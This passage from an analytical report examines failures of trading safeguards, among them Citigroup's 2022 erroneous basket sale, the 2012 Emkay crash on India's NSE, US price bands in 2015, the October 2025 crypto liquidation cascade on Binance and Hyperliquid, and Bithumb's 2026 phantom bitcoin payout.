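Another failure began in January 2021, when technology staff set out to remove checks in the bank's order router that duplicated CitiSmart's. Because of a software bug, the change also disabled three other checks, on duplicate orders, volume and price. In May the router began repeatedly sending orders for a single client's trade, at about 600 a second. An exchange noticed at 14:27, and the bank's staff had stopped the router by 14:45, after it had sent 1,066,493 orders. At that rate, the fault had been running for roughly 12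 minutes before the exchange noticed. The bank's own monitoring had missed it because it relied on alerts from one of the disabled checks. Knight had disabled its router's count of trades by a similar accident.

The regulator had written to Citigroup and other firms in August 2020 to stress the importance of automatic hard and soft blocks on large trades. Citigroup assessed itself against the letter, found weaknesses on all 11 of its points, and in March 2021 promised 59 improvements. Thirteen months later, on the day of the mistaken sale, the European desk still had no hard limit on the value of a basket.

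### The cost to the bank and the market

The $1.4 billion of sales took place on exchanges in 13 countries, from Portugal to Finland. The index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the fall lasted only a few minutes. The FCA says only that the sales "coincided with" the fall. The timing makes them by far the most likely cause, although anyone else who sold as prices dropped would have added to the fall.

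Citigroup bore the $48 million loss, and neither regulator estimates what other investors lost by selling at the temporarily low prices. The bank was fined about £61.6 million for breaking UK rules that require effective controls on automated trading, with £27.8 million going to the FCA and £33.9 million to the Prudential Regulation Authority. It did not dispute the findings, according to the FCA, and received a 30% discount on both fines for settling early. 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the Prudential Regulation Authority, describes the case as that regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

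The FCA based its fine on the revenue of the desks that used PTE, which it calculated as £480.8 million. It took 15% of this, reduced the result by 45% for the bank's cooperation and repairs, among other factors, and then applied the discount. It counted revenue from May 2013, when the New York desk installed the missing limit.

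## Trading halts in Mumbai, 2012, and New York, 2015: stops that came late or did harm

Citigroup's 2022 mistake had a close precedent. On 5 October 2012 a dealer at Emkay Global, a Mumbai broker, also typed the value of a sale into the field for the number of index units. No limit at the broker or the exchange blocked the order, so only a trading halt could stop it. The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) was supposed to halt trading once the Nifty, its index of 50 large companies, had fallen 10%, but the index fell more than 15% before trading stopped.

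### Ten seconds in Mumbai

The Securities Appellate Tribunal's *Emkay Global Financial Services Limited v. National Stock Exchange of India* (2014), a judgment on whether the trades should stand, gives a second-by-second account of the morning. The dealer's computer crashed at 8:30. Emkay's technicians replaced it and installed a fresh copy of the order software, but nobody set limits on order size. Brokers on the other side of the trades later said this story was invented, arguing that the order had come from a computer with a different network address. The dispute hardly matters, because Emkay had set no limits on its server either.

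A client wanted to sell a basket of Nifty shares, and the dealer's part of the sale was worth ₹1.7 million, or about $33,000. The dealer chose "Based on Quantity" instead of "Based on Value" and typed 1,700,000. One unit of the basket cost about ₹5,700, so the order came to roughly ₹9.8 billion. The screen showed enormous figures for the total and for the quantity of each share, but the dealer clicked "OK" at 9:50:54.

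According to NSE (2012), the basket reached the exchange as 59 market orders. They traded at lower and lower prices. The dealer noticed the mistake after four seconds and tried to cancel, but could not. By the time the market stopped at 9:51:04, Emkay had sold shares for about ₹6.5 billion, or $125 million.

Many Indian shares had individual price bands, which kept them from moving more than 20% in a day. But The Leap Journal's *SAT order on NSE actions after Emkay* (2014) points out that these bands did not cover the Nifty shares, because they had derivatives. Only the index-based halt applied to them.

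### Why trading continued past 10%

India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), had required index-based trading halts since July 2001. SEBI's *Index based market wide circuit breaker in compulsory rolling settlement* (2001) set them at index moves of 10%, 15% and 20%, each of which was meant to stop trading in shares and share derivatives nationwide at the same time. The exchanges converted the percentages into index points every quarter. A Ministry of Finance reply to parliament, reposted by TaxTMI, gives the figures for that day.

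| Point in the fall | Nifty | Points below the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| Previous close | 5,787.60 | 0 |
| 10% halt level | 5,217.60 | 570 |
| 15% halt level | 4,927.60 | 860 |
| Lowest point | 4,888.20 | 899.40 |

The index crossed the 10% level at 9:50:58, and more than a third of the fall came after that. NSE denied any malfunction. It told the tribunal that it had stopped accepting new orders at once, but needed six seconds to pass the halt across its trading engines and the linked systems for risk, surveillance and index calculation. Meanwhile, the engines kept matching the orders they already held. The same process had taken 13 seconds in May 2009.

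Refusing new orders could not stop Emkay's sale, because all 59 orders had entered the system before the index fell. It may have made the fall worse, because for six seconds the exchange turned away anyone who wanted to buy at the new low prices while Emkay's sell orders kept trading against the remaining buy orders.

SEBI found in October 2014 that NSE had not sent a halt signal to its matching engines when the index fell more than 10%, according to Firstpost's *Nifty crash case* (2014). SEBI also criticised the exchange for relying on brokers' limits and having no system of its own to manage the risk if those limits failed. It censured NSE and ordered an independent review of its systems.

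The cost of the six seconds is uncertain. Emkay claimed that they raised its loss from about ₹190 million to ₹510 million. A.S. Lamba, a tribunal member who wrote a separate opinion, objected that Emkay had not shown how it reached these figures, and that only ₹50 million of shares had traded between the 10% level and the low. The two accounts can hardly both be right, since selling ₹50 million of shares too cheaply would not normally lose ₹320 million. Lamba may have confused two figures, because ₹50 million is also the value of the Emkay orders that traded after the market reopened.

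### A quick reopening

NSE began a reopening auction at 10:00:22 and resumed normal trading at 10:05. SEBI alleged that its rules required a two-hour halt, according to ABCAUS's *SEBI directions to NSE on Failure to implement circuit breaker at 10%*. NSE replied that it had consulted SEBI, that it knew the cause, and that a long halt would have spread panic. Nifty futures were trading normally, and the main index at BSE, a rival exchange, had not fallen.

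SEBI also criticised NSE for leaving its derivatives market open. Yet the prices there were some of the best evidence that the fall in the Nifty was false, and at 10:01 Emkay bought futures and options there as a hedge. Halting derivatives too would have cut off that evidence and prevented the hedge. If bad news had caused the fall, however, the selling could have moved to the open derivatives market.

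Emkay's unfilled orders were still in the system when trading resumed, and some traded before the broker cancelled the rest. Since October 2013 the exchange has cancelled all outstanding orders at a market-wide halt (NSE's *Index based market-wide circuit filter mechanism* (2013)). To address the six-second delay, SEBI's *Index based market-wide circuit breaker mechanism* (2015) requires exchanges to recalculate the index after every trade in one of its shares, stop matching orders when the index crosses a limit, and give halt messages priority over other traffic. Exchanges must use dedicated systems for these tasks.

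These changes would have stopped the Nifty close to the 10% level, but Emkay's orders would still have driven it that far. SEBI therefore also capped single orders at about ₹100 million, according to Firstpost's *Sebi gets cracking, sets new rules to prevent flash crashes*. Emkay's 59 orders averaged about ₹165 million, so the cap would have blocked the largest. But 59 orders just under the cap could still total ₹5.9 billion, and Citigroup's limit on single orders had the same weakness.

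### Who paid

Emkay bought the shares back that day and put its loss at about ₹510 million, or 8% of what it had sold. NSE fined it ₹2.5 million and refused to cancel the trades. According to Firstpost's *Legal tangle* (2014), the exchange's panel held that one member's gross negligence should not undo 60,000 trades with 14,000 clients.

NSE's rules allowed it to cancel a trade for a "material mistake", and Emkay argued that a mistake this large was obviously material. The tribunal's majority disagreed. It reasoned that if size decided the matter, a broker that typed ₹10 billion instead of ₹100 million could recover its money while one that typed ₹1 billion could not, which would favour the more careless broker. This reasoning is consistent, but the ruling let buyers keep a windfall. In 2013 Goldman Sachs, at least as careless as Emkay, escaped most of its loss under US rules based mainly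 on price.

The tribunal had doubts about two brokers, Inventure and Prakash K Shah, which together had bought about ₹3.7 billion of the shares. Both had buy orders waiting far below the market price. Inventure's buy orders that day came to ₹10.8 billion, 271 times the collateral it had available at the exchange. The tribunal told NSE to reconsider its decision on the trades with these two brokers but upheld it on the rest.

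The majority treated the two brokers' low bids as partly responsible for the fall in the index. That is hard to accept, because without those bids Emkay's market orders would have traded at even lower prices. The lack of collateral is a better objection, since the brokers might have been unable to pay if prices had kept falling. According to the Securities Appellate Tribunal's *Emkay Global Financial Services Ltd* (2015), the parties later proposed a settlement, an NSE committee declined to record it in December 2014, and the parties appealed again. Some of the loss may therefore have moved from Emkay to the buyers.

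### How the US price bands work

After the crash of May 2010, the US gave each share its own moving price band. The mechanism, known as limit up-limit down, started in 2013 and applies at every trading venue, so traders can no longer avoid a limit by sending an order to another exchange.

Suppose trades in a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the past five minutes. This average is the reference price, and the normal band for such a share is 5% either side of it, so no venue may trade the share below $95 or above $105. Most smaller companies' shares have a 10% band. In 2015, the bands were twice as wide during the first 15 minutes of the trading day and near the close.

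If sellers lower their best offer to $95, the share enters a limit state, which lasts up to 15 seconds. Trading continues if buyers take all the shares on offer at that price, or if the sellers cancel. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it everywhere for five minutes, then reopens trading with an auction.

Because the reference price follows the market, the band catches only sudden moves. A share that loses 1% a minute falls by about a quarter in half an hour, but it stays roughly 3% below its five-minute average and never reaches a 5% band.

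### More than a thousand pauses

On the morning of 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after falls at home and abroad. Between 9:30 and 9:45, over a fifth of the shares in the S&P 500 fell 10% or more below the previous day's close, as did over two-fifths of those in the Nasdaq-100, according to the SEC staff research note *Equity Market Volatility*. By the usual count, there were 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds that day.

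Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded products, mainly funds that hold a basket of shares, as SPY does. Mary Jo White, who chaired the SEC, said that some of these products had traded far below the value of their holdings (Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*). In *US Equity Market Structure*, Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) called the day the first true test of the reforms made after 2010. They judged that the market worked for most of the day and that the trouble came in the first hour. Their employer, BlackRock, runs many exchange-traded funds.

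Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. If the fund trades below that value, they buy it and sell the shares. They can do this only if they know what the shares are worth and can sell them.

Suppose a fund holds equal dollar amounts of 100 stocks and was worth $100 at the previous close. Eighty of the stocks are trading, down 5% on average, and contribute $76. The other 20 have paused or have not opened yet. If they reopen 5% down, the fund is worth $95, but if they reopen 30% down, it is worth only $90. An arbitrageur cannot tell which will happen, and cannot sell those 20 stocks to hedge its risk. It may bid $88, or stop bidding. A private investor's market order then trades at whatever lower bid remains, and the fund soon hits its price band.

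The pauses meant to protect shares made the funds harder to price. When trading in a fund also paused, investors lost a way to hedge the shares it held.

The rules for restarting a fund could also delay its recovery. They kept the auction's reopening price close to recent trades, even if those trades had been absurd, and the new band then started from the reopening price. For example, a fund worth $90 that has dropped to $60 and has a 10% band can rise only to $66 before it pauses again. If each auction reopens it at the edge of the last band, it pauses at $66, $72.60, $79.86 and $87.85 before it can reach $90, which takes at least 20 minutes. Real auctions did not always follow this pattern, but a fund could pause repeatedly on the way up as well as on the way down.

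According to Katten's *Research Note Equity Market Volatility*, the exchanges also lacked a uniform approach. *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) reports that the SEC staff made no policy recommendations. The exchanges proposed changes, which took effect mainly in 2016 and 2017. Under the new rules, if an auction cannot fill the waiting market orders within its permitted price range, the listing exchange extends the pause by five minutes and widens the range. Other venues cannot resume trading the share until the listing exchange reopens it. A single pause can last longer, but trading is less likely to restart at a bad price and stop again.

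### Market-wide halts

A market-wide halt depends on the loss since the previous close, so it can catch a slow decline that a moving band misses. In the US, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes after 3:25 p.m., and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The index did not fall 7% on 24 August 2015. India's halts are longer. According to NSE, a 10% move before 1 p.m. now stops trading for 45 minutes, followed by a 15-minute auction.

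The 7% threshold halted the US market four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The halts, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, were the first market-wide ones since 1997. On the first three days the index had fallen more than 7% by the close, with a loss of about 12% on 16 March. On 18 March it partly recovered and closed about 5% lower. It did not reach the 13% threshold on any of the four days. This record does not show whether the halts helped, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

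### Whether a halt hastens the selling

Investors who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being trapped, and their selling pushes prices closer to the level that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues studied it with a mathematical model of a market that closes after a large fall.

For example, suppose an investor has $100 of her own and borrows $300 to buy $400 of shares. While the market is open, she can sell some after each small fall and keep her debt covered. During a halt she cannot sell, and if the shares reopen 25% lower, she has lost her $100. She therefore needs to sell some of her shares before the halt begins. If many investors do the same, the price depends more and more on the more cautious investors who buy from them.

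In the model, volatility rises steeply as the price approaches the threshold, which makes the halt more likely. The researchers found supporting evidence in market data. In their view, a halt does harm when it prevents investors from sharing risk sensibly, but can do good when it interrupts irrational speculation.

A working group of US exchanges and financial firms judged the four halts of March 2020 more favourably in its 2021 report. It examined how the market behaved before and after each halt, and concluded that the halts had calmed volatility without doing harm. It saw no significant magnet effect. The group's members run the halts or trade under them, so they had a stake in the findings. Four halts are also a small sample, and three of them came within about five minutes of the opening, which left little time for a magnet effect to appear.

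*How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) used Nasdaq order data to compare pauses in single shares with similar trading that was not paused. Pauses helped the market find a new price, but afterwards volatility rose and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive. The evidence supports halts as a way to collect orders and find a price, but gives much weaker support to the idea that they calm people down.

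None of this explains the Mumbai crash, in which one typing mistake made the Nifty fall 10% in four seconds. The fall was too quick for fear of a halt to play much part.

### Stopping everyone or stopping one source

A trading halt stops everyone, including the buyers who would steady the price, while a refusal at the firm stops only the faulty orders. The Nifty bounced back as soon as trading resumed, so there were plenty of willing buyers in Mumbai, whom the exchange had kept out for 14 minutes because of a mistake at one terminal. If Emkay had capped its baskets at ₹100 million, almost 60 times the intended sale, its own software would have refused the order and everyone else could have kept trading.

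On 24 August 2015 thousands of investors wanted to sell, most of them for ordinary reasons. There was no faulty order to refuse, and a limit at any one firm would have made little difference. The same was true in March 2020. A halt is most useful in such a crisis, or when an exchange cannot tell whose orders are at fault, as in May 2010, when futures trading paused for five seconds. It is a poor substitute for a broker's own limits, because it begins only after faulty orders have moved the price.

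## Crypto exchanges, 2025 and 2026: forced sales and sales of coins that did not exist

In the cases so far, brokers and their clients sent the orders. A crypto exchange, where customers trade bitcoin and other digital currencies, also sends its own orders. When a customer trading with borrowed money runs short of collateral, a program called a *liquidation engine* forcibly closes the position.

On 10 October 2025, automated systems at several exchanges closed about $19 billion of positions, by the usual count. They closed some because Binance, the largest crypto exchange, had valued collateral at prices far below those on other exchanges. Four months later, the South Korean exchange Bithumb credited customers with 620,000 bitcoin it did not have, and some customers sold coins they had been credited.

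### How a liquidation engine decides to sell

Most crypto derivatives are perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. To keep the contract's price close to the currency's, buyers and sellers of the contract regularly pay each other. A customer puts up only part of a contract's value as collateral, also called margin. According to *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025), some exchanges let customers hold positions worth up to 125 times their collateral, compared with roughly 10 to 15 times for share index futures in Chicago.

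Suppose a customer deposits $1,000 and buys $10,000 of bitcoin futures. The other $9,000 is in effect borrowed, although nobody makes a loan. In Chitra's version of this example, the engine sells the futures once the price has fallen 9%.

| Fall in bitcoin | Loss on the position | Collateral left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 | $500 | The position stays open |
| 9% | $900 | $100 | The engine sells |
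| 10% | $1,000 | $0 | The customer has nothing left |
| 12% | $1,200 | −$200 | Somebody else must cover $200 |

The engine sells at 9% rather than 10% because it needs time to find a buyer. If the price drop jumps from 5% to 12%, or nobody bids in between, the sale comes too late.

The customer accepts these rules when opening the position, so the engine can sell without anyone's approval as soon as the account's value falls below the set level. To calculate that value, the engine needs a price for the contract and, if the collateral isn't cash, a price for the collateral. Both come from a price feed, which crypto traders call an oracle. If the feed is wrong, the engine can sell a position that the customer had enough collateral to keep.

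Each forced sale can also push the price down far enough to trigger others, much as one stop order triggered the next in May 2010. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) uses a log of individual liquidations to study this process in October 2025 and describes it as subcritical, meaning that each forced sale set off fewer than one more on average. Such a chain magnifies an outside shock but eventually dies out. For example, if 100 sales set off 80, those set off 64, and so on, the chain ends after about 500 sales in total.

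### 10 October 2025

Share and crypto prices were already falling that day after news about a trade war. Traders held more than $100 billion of bitcoin futures and options. The worst of the crash lasted only minutes. The times below are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:16 | Hyperliquid, a smaller exchange, begins closing winning positions to cover losses |
| 21:18 | Binance's system for moving money between a customer's accounts slows down |
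| 21:20–21:21 | Prices on Binance reach their lowest point |
| 21:36 | Binance's reference prices for three collateral tokens begin to go wrong |
| 21:51 | Transfers between accounts recover |
| 22:15 | The reference prices return to normal |

Binance's own report, summarised in *Binance pins crypto's worst-ever liquidation day on macro risks, not exchange failure* (2026), describes buyers withdrawing in a similar way to May 2010. Market makers' automatic controls cut their exposure as prices fell, and buy orders nearly vanished on several exchanges.

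Forced sales then filled buy orders that their owners had probably forgotten. ATOM, a currency worth about $3.50 two days later, briefly traded below one cent on Binance. The exchange said that sell orders had matched old buy orders, some from 2019, that nobody had cancelled. An order with no expiry date stays active until someone cancels it, so these could still be filled even though their prices no longer reflected anyone's view of what ATOM was worth.

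The bitcoin price gave little warning of the October 2025 liquidations. Before some crashes, a market takes longer and longer to settle after each small disturbance. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* reports that an earlier part of the same research found this pattern in five of seven large crypto liquidation episodes, but not in October 2025.

### Why $19 billion is a minimum

Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) calls the $19 billion a record for a single day. The data firm CoinGlass had counted $19.1 billion across 1.6 million traders but warned that the true total was probably much higher (CoinGlass, *Hyperliquid founder criticizes CEXs for underreporting liquidation data after market wipeout*).

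The gap comes from how exchanges publish liquidations. Binance's technical page *Liquidation Order Streams* states that the exchange publishes only the latest liquidation in each contract in any second. If the exchange closes 50 positions in one bitcoin contract within that second, outsiders see one. The crypto research firm Arcane (2022) noted that Binance and its competitor Bybit both restricted their data in this way in 2021.

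Jeff Yan, Hyperliquid's founder, suggested that the published figures could be a hundred times too low under some conditions. Yan competes with Binance, and his figure describes a burst of activity rather than the whole day. Binance has stopped supplying its older liquidation files, so *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) infers forced sales from other trading data. Nobody outside the exchanges can say how far above $19 billion the total was.

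The figure also measures the size of positions, not what their owners lost. In the example above, closing the position after a 9% fall adds $9,100 to the total, while the customer has lost $900.

### Collateral at 65 cents

Binance let customers use many tokens as collateral. One was USDe, which its issuer, Ethena, aims to keep at a dollar. Two others, WBETH and BNSOL, represent the currencies ether and SOL that holders have locked up to earn a return. 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility* lists how far each token fell.

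| Token | Lowest price on Binance | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| USDe | $0.65 | About $0.99 on the trading platforms Curve and Uniswap |
| WBETH | $431 | Lowest price of ether: $3,435 |
| BNSOL | $35 | Lowest price of SOL: $169 |

At the low, WBETH traded at an eighth of the price of ether. According to The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy*, Binance was valuing collateral using prices from its own order books instead of prices across several exchanges. Few people were bidding for these tokens on Binance, so modest selling there could lower the official value of everyone's collateral.

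Suppose the customer in the earlier example had deposited 1,000 USDe instead of $1,000, and bitcoin had fallen 6%, causing a loss of $600. At the price of USDe on other platforms, the collateral is worth $990, which leaves $390, enough to keep the position open. At Binance's price, the collateral is worth $650, which leaves $50, so the engine sells.

Normally, other traders would have closed the gap by buying USDe at 65 cents on Binance and selling it elsewhere. That evening, heavy traffic on the Ethereum network, which carries many of these tokens, slowed transfers between exchanges. Binance's internal transfers were also slow for the first 15 minutes of the false prices, so customers with spare money in another Binance account may have been unable to add it as collateral in time. Some customers saw balances of zero on their screens.

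Binance had already seen a weakness in its method. Days before the crash, it announced that it would value WBETH and BNSOL for margin purposes by their intrinsic worth rather than their trading price, but the change evidently came too late.

### Binance's explanation and its repairs

Binance argued that the false prices could not have caused the crash because they came after it. Markets had hit their lowest point about 15 minutes earlier, and about 75% of the day's liquidations had already happened. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, called the accusations against the exchange far-fetched.

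The times come from Binance, but Hyperliquid's public records support the order of events. They show that losses there were already too large for ordinary liquidation at 21:16, 20 minutes before Binance's reference prices went wrong. According to CoinGecko, Star Xu, who runs the competing exchange OKX, blamed irresponsible marketing campaigns by "certain companies". Such campaigns could explain why customers had built up so much risk, but not why prices fell when they did.

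Binance's defence covers only what started the crash. A quarter of the liquidations came after the false prices began, and Binance accepted that these prices had contributed to some of them (AMBCrypto). Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly held Binance responsible for those sales, blaming a badly built oracle (The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*). Ethena's Guy Young objected to the claim that USDe had lost its link to the dollar, because its price had diverged on only one exchange. Judging by the prices on other platforms, he and Qureshi were right.

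The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) reports that by 12 October Binance had paid customers who held the three tokens as collateral between 21:36 and 22:16, along with some who had lost money through delayed transfers. It paid the first group the difference between the price at which the engine had liquidated them and the market price at midnight. By January the total had passed $328 million, and Bloomberg put Binance's total offers to customers and businesses at around $600 million.

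Binance also changed the index it uses to value the tokens. It added each token's redemption price, the amount a holder can get by returning the token to its issuer, and set a soft minimum for USDe. If the redemption price is $1 and counts for half of the index, a market price of 65 cents produces an index value of 82.5 cents. The customer in the example then has $225 left and keeps the position. Binance later tightened its limits on price deviations and made more use of prices from other exchanges. *Gone in 60 Seconds*, by the law firm Seward & Kissel, also suggests that an index drawn from several exchanges might have changed the outcome.

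With a minimum price, an engine would go on treating USDe as good collateral even if it really became worthless, and the exchange would find out too late that nothing of value backed its customers' positions.

### Closing the winners

When liquidation cannot cover the losses, most exchanges use automatic deleveraging, or ADL. Every perpetual future has a buyer and a seller, so each losing position has a winning one on the other side. Under ADL, the exchange forcibly closes some of the winning positions.

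Suppose a customer with $1,000 of collateral buys 100 contracts at $100 each, and another customer sells 100 at the same price. The price collapses and the best remaining bid is $80. If the exchange sold the buyer's contracts at $80, the loss would be $2,000, twice the collateral. Instead, it closes both positions at $90, so the buyer loses $1,000 and the seller gains $1,000 rather than the $2,000 available at $80. The exchange owes nothing.

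The exchange has to choose which winning positions to close. Chitra estimates that well over 95% of trading in perpetual futures takes place on exchanges that rank accounts by multiplying percentage profit by leverage, a formula BitMEX had introduced by 2016. A customer who is 20% ahead with tenfold leverage scores 2, and one who is 60% ahead with twofold leverage scores 1.2. The exchange closes the first customer's position completely before it closes any of the second's.

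Auto-deleveraging (ADL) can harm a customer who took little risk. Someone may own one currency and sell futures on another, so that a general fall in prices costs them nothing overall. Seward & Kissel point out that if the exchange closes the winning half, the customer keeps the losing half and may face liquidation.

Clearing houses for ordinary futures also share extreme losses among their members, but people usually decide how to do so at the time. In March 2022, the London Metal Exchange suspended trading and cancelled trades already made after a sudden rise in the price of nickel, and lawsuits followed. Auto-deleveraging (ADL) is faster, and customers can read its rules in advance.

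### What Hyperliquid's records show

Researchers could study ADL on Hyperliquid because the exchange publishes its rules and trades. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) notes that Binance does not reveal enough for outsiders to check its individual decisions.

Hyperliquid first tries to sell a failing position in the order book. If the account's value drops below two-thirds of the required minimum, a vault funded by other users takes over the position, according to OtterSec's *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help*. If that is not enough, auto-deleveraging (ADL) follows. On 10 October the exchange closed $2.1 billion of positions in about 12 minutes, through 34,983 ADL trades that affected 19,337 accounts.

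Chitra, who works for the risk-modelling company Gauntlet, estimated that Hyperliquid took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more from the winners than it needed. He put the losing accounts' shortfall at about $100.1 million. To estimate the excess, he calculated how much more the winners would have had without ADL and compared that with the amount the exchange needed in each wave.

An earlier version of the study led to reports of about $650 million in excess losses. Critics objected that ADL takes customers' profits, not the collateral they deposited, and Chitra corrected his method. The corrected figure is lower, but it is still an estimate from partial data. Yan accused Chitra of spreading lies, and Hyperliquid's supporters pointed to his investments in competitors (Protos' *Outdated algorithm caused $650M excess losses on Hyperliquid, report*).

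Campbell, Hey and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging*, examined whether Hyperliquid had closed the right accounts. They used trade records and account data to rebuild customers' positions just before the first wave, at 21:16:05, then simulated further price moves and measured how much customers' accounts would fall short on average. They compared the real closures with two alternatives. One, "water-filling", reduces the riskiest accounts first until they are level with the next riskiest, then reduces both groups together. The other was the best allocation a computer could find.

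| Method | Expected shortfall | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperliquid's actual closures | $538.3 million | 32.5% |
| Water-filling | $532.2 million | 90.1% |
| Best allocation found | $531.2 million | 100% |

Hyperliquid achieved only a third of the possible improvement, mainly because it closed many accounts completely, with little regard for their leverage. But the possible improvement was only about $7 million, or 1.3%, the difference between the first and last rows. A better choice of accounts would therefore have helped the customers involved much more than it would have improved the exchange's safety.

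Water-filling took less than four seconds to calculate, while the best allocation took about 32 hours, far too long for a crash that lasted minutes. Not every customer would prefer water-filling, because it would have taken 40% of the first wave from a single account, whereas Hyperliquid took at most about 11% from any one account.

Yan defended ADL on other grounds, claiming that it had made users hundreds of millions of dollars by closing their positions at good prices. An analysis by Jia and colleagues, which Campbell and colleagues cite, gives this some support. It found that the forced closures had turned out well for short sellers because they took place near the lowest prices. This does not necessarily contradict Chitra, who compared the closures with prices at the time or shortly afterwards. A good closing price also does not help a customer who needed the short position as a hedge.

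Hyperliquid's market took weeks to recover. Lim (2026), in *Two-Regime Liquidity Recovery After a Perpetual Futures Liquidation Cascade*, followed five of its contracts for 23 days. The gap between buying and selling prices returned almost to normal, but on four of the five contracts, the quantity on offer at the best prices was still 66% to 79% of its earlier level.

### When waiting makes the loss bigger

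Pausing the engines to let people look at the market would have been dangerous for most of the positions that evening. Suppose an exchange has $1 billion of positions like the one in the first example. If its engine sells after a 9% fall, customers have $10 million of collateral left. If it waits and sells after a 12% fall, their losses exceed their collateral by $20 million, and the exchange must cover the shortfall itself, take the money from winning customers, or become insolvent. Waiting also leaves more positions for ADL to deal with.

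That argument holds when the price is real. Bitcoin was falling everywhere, so an engine that ignored the fall would have made the losses bigger. USDe was at 65 cents on Binance and 99 cents elsewhere, so a delay of 40 minutes would have spared customers a sale at no cost to the exchange. An engine can distinguish the two situations by comparing prices across exchanges, and can stop lowering the value of the collateral while those prices differ widely. It can still sell a position for other reasons, such as a fall in bitcoin that has used up even correctly valued collateral.

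A false price caused forced sales again in July 2026, this time in a Hyperliquid contract that tracks shares of the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix. Allium Research's *A 24/7 Equity Perp on Hyperliquid Liquidated $59M in Minutes* reports that the price feed dropped from $1,131.40 to $890.14 within a minute. The exchange liquidated 960 accounts, which held about $57.4 million of positions and lost $17.3 million, according to an analysis relayed by LongPort. It also forcibly closed the positions of 100 winning customers.

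The feed came from Trade.xyz, the company that ran this market, not from Hyperliquid. Trade.xyz promised to reimburse the losses, according to Sandmark's *Hyperliquid Market Operator To Reimburse SK Hynix Perp Liquidation Losses*. Whoever supplies the price in such a market can in effect force the sale of customers' positions. A 21% fall in one minute should have prompted a check, although a lower price was easier to believe because chip shares were already falling that week.

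### Bithumb credits 620,000 bitcoin

A wrong price caused Binance's engine to sell real positions, as its rules required. On Friday 6 February 2026, Bithumb's customers sold bitcoin that did not exist, at genuine market prices.

Bithumb, South Korea's second-largest crypto exchange, was giving 249 customers small cash prizes totaling 620,000 won ($420). At about 7 p.m. an employee entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won. The winners received an average of about 2,490 bitcoin each, and one received 50,000. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb mistakenly records 620,000 bitcoin token payout, exposes internal structural flaws* (2026) puts the total at about $41 billion. South Korea's Financial Services Commission confirmed the incident two days later in *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (2026).

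Financial News (2026) reported that 695 customers had each received 2,000 bitcoin, but that would come to 1.39 million bitcoin. The figure of 249 customers fits the total.

Like most crypto exchanges, Bithumb keeps customers' coins in its own digital wallets and records trades in an internal ledger. Only the ledger had changed, and it now showed roughly 665,000 bitcoin when Bithumb held about 46,000. The software that accepted sell orders relied on the ledger, so customers could sell false balances as easily as real ones.

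Bithumb discovered the mistake at 7:20 p.m. and took about 15 more minutes to halt trading and withdrawals, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Report's *South Korea's Bithumb mistakenly sends 620,000 bitcoins to users* (2026), citing the news agency Yonhap, puts the block on the affected accounts at 7:40 p.m. The block therefore came 35 to 40 minutes after the mistake, and about half of that time passed before Bithumb noticed it. Meanwhile, some winners sold, and the price on Bithumb dropped by as much as 17% while other markets barely moved, according to Coinpaprika's *Bithumb $44B Bitcoin Glitch*.

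Bithumb took back 618,212 bitcoin, or 99.7%, by correcting its own ledger before anybody had traded them. Customers had sold the remaining 1,788, and Bithumb recovered 93% of those, which left about 125 outstanding on 9 February (Jin (2026), in *Bithumb’s Bitcoin blooper exposes structural weakness at crypto exchanges*). Mizuho could not undo its error this way when it sold more J-Com shares than existed, because other firms had bought them.

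Bithumb could not have covered even those 1,788 from its own holdings. At the end of September 2025 it owned 175 bitcoin, and the other 42,619 in its wallets belonged to customers. The head of South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service, Lee Chan-jin, said that customers who had cashed out without asking must return the bitcoin itself. The price had risen since they sold, so buying the bitcoin back would cost them more than they had received.

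Bithumb promised 110% of the price difference to customers who had sold their own bitcoin cheaply during the dip. The Korea Times (2026) reports that the exchange reimbursed users about 2.5 billion won, or $1.6 million.

### The missing comparison

Bithumb's system credited the prizes without checking whether the exchange held enough bitcoin to pay them. Its competitor Upbit had built that check into its system in 2017. The mistake had a well-known precedent in South Korea. In 2018 an employee at the broker Samsung Securities entered a dividend in shares instead of cash, and people sold shares that the company had never issued.

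The Financial Services Commission inspected the country's five main crypto exchanges after the error. In *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026), it reported that three of them compared the ledger with the wallets only once every 24 hours. None had adequately prepared for a kill switch that would stop trading when the two disagreed. The commission now requires a comparison every five minutes, with an automatic stop if the gap is large. Exchanges must also have a second party check the entry for manual payments, such as prizes, and automatically block any such payment whose unit or quantity differs from the plan.

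If Bithumb had run a comparison every five minutes, it would have stopped trading by about 7:05 p.m., half an hour earlier than it did. Customers could still have sold in those first minutes, so the check before the payment is more valuable.

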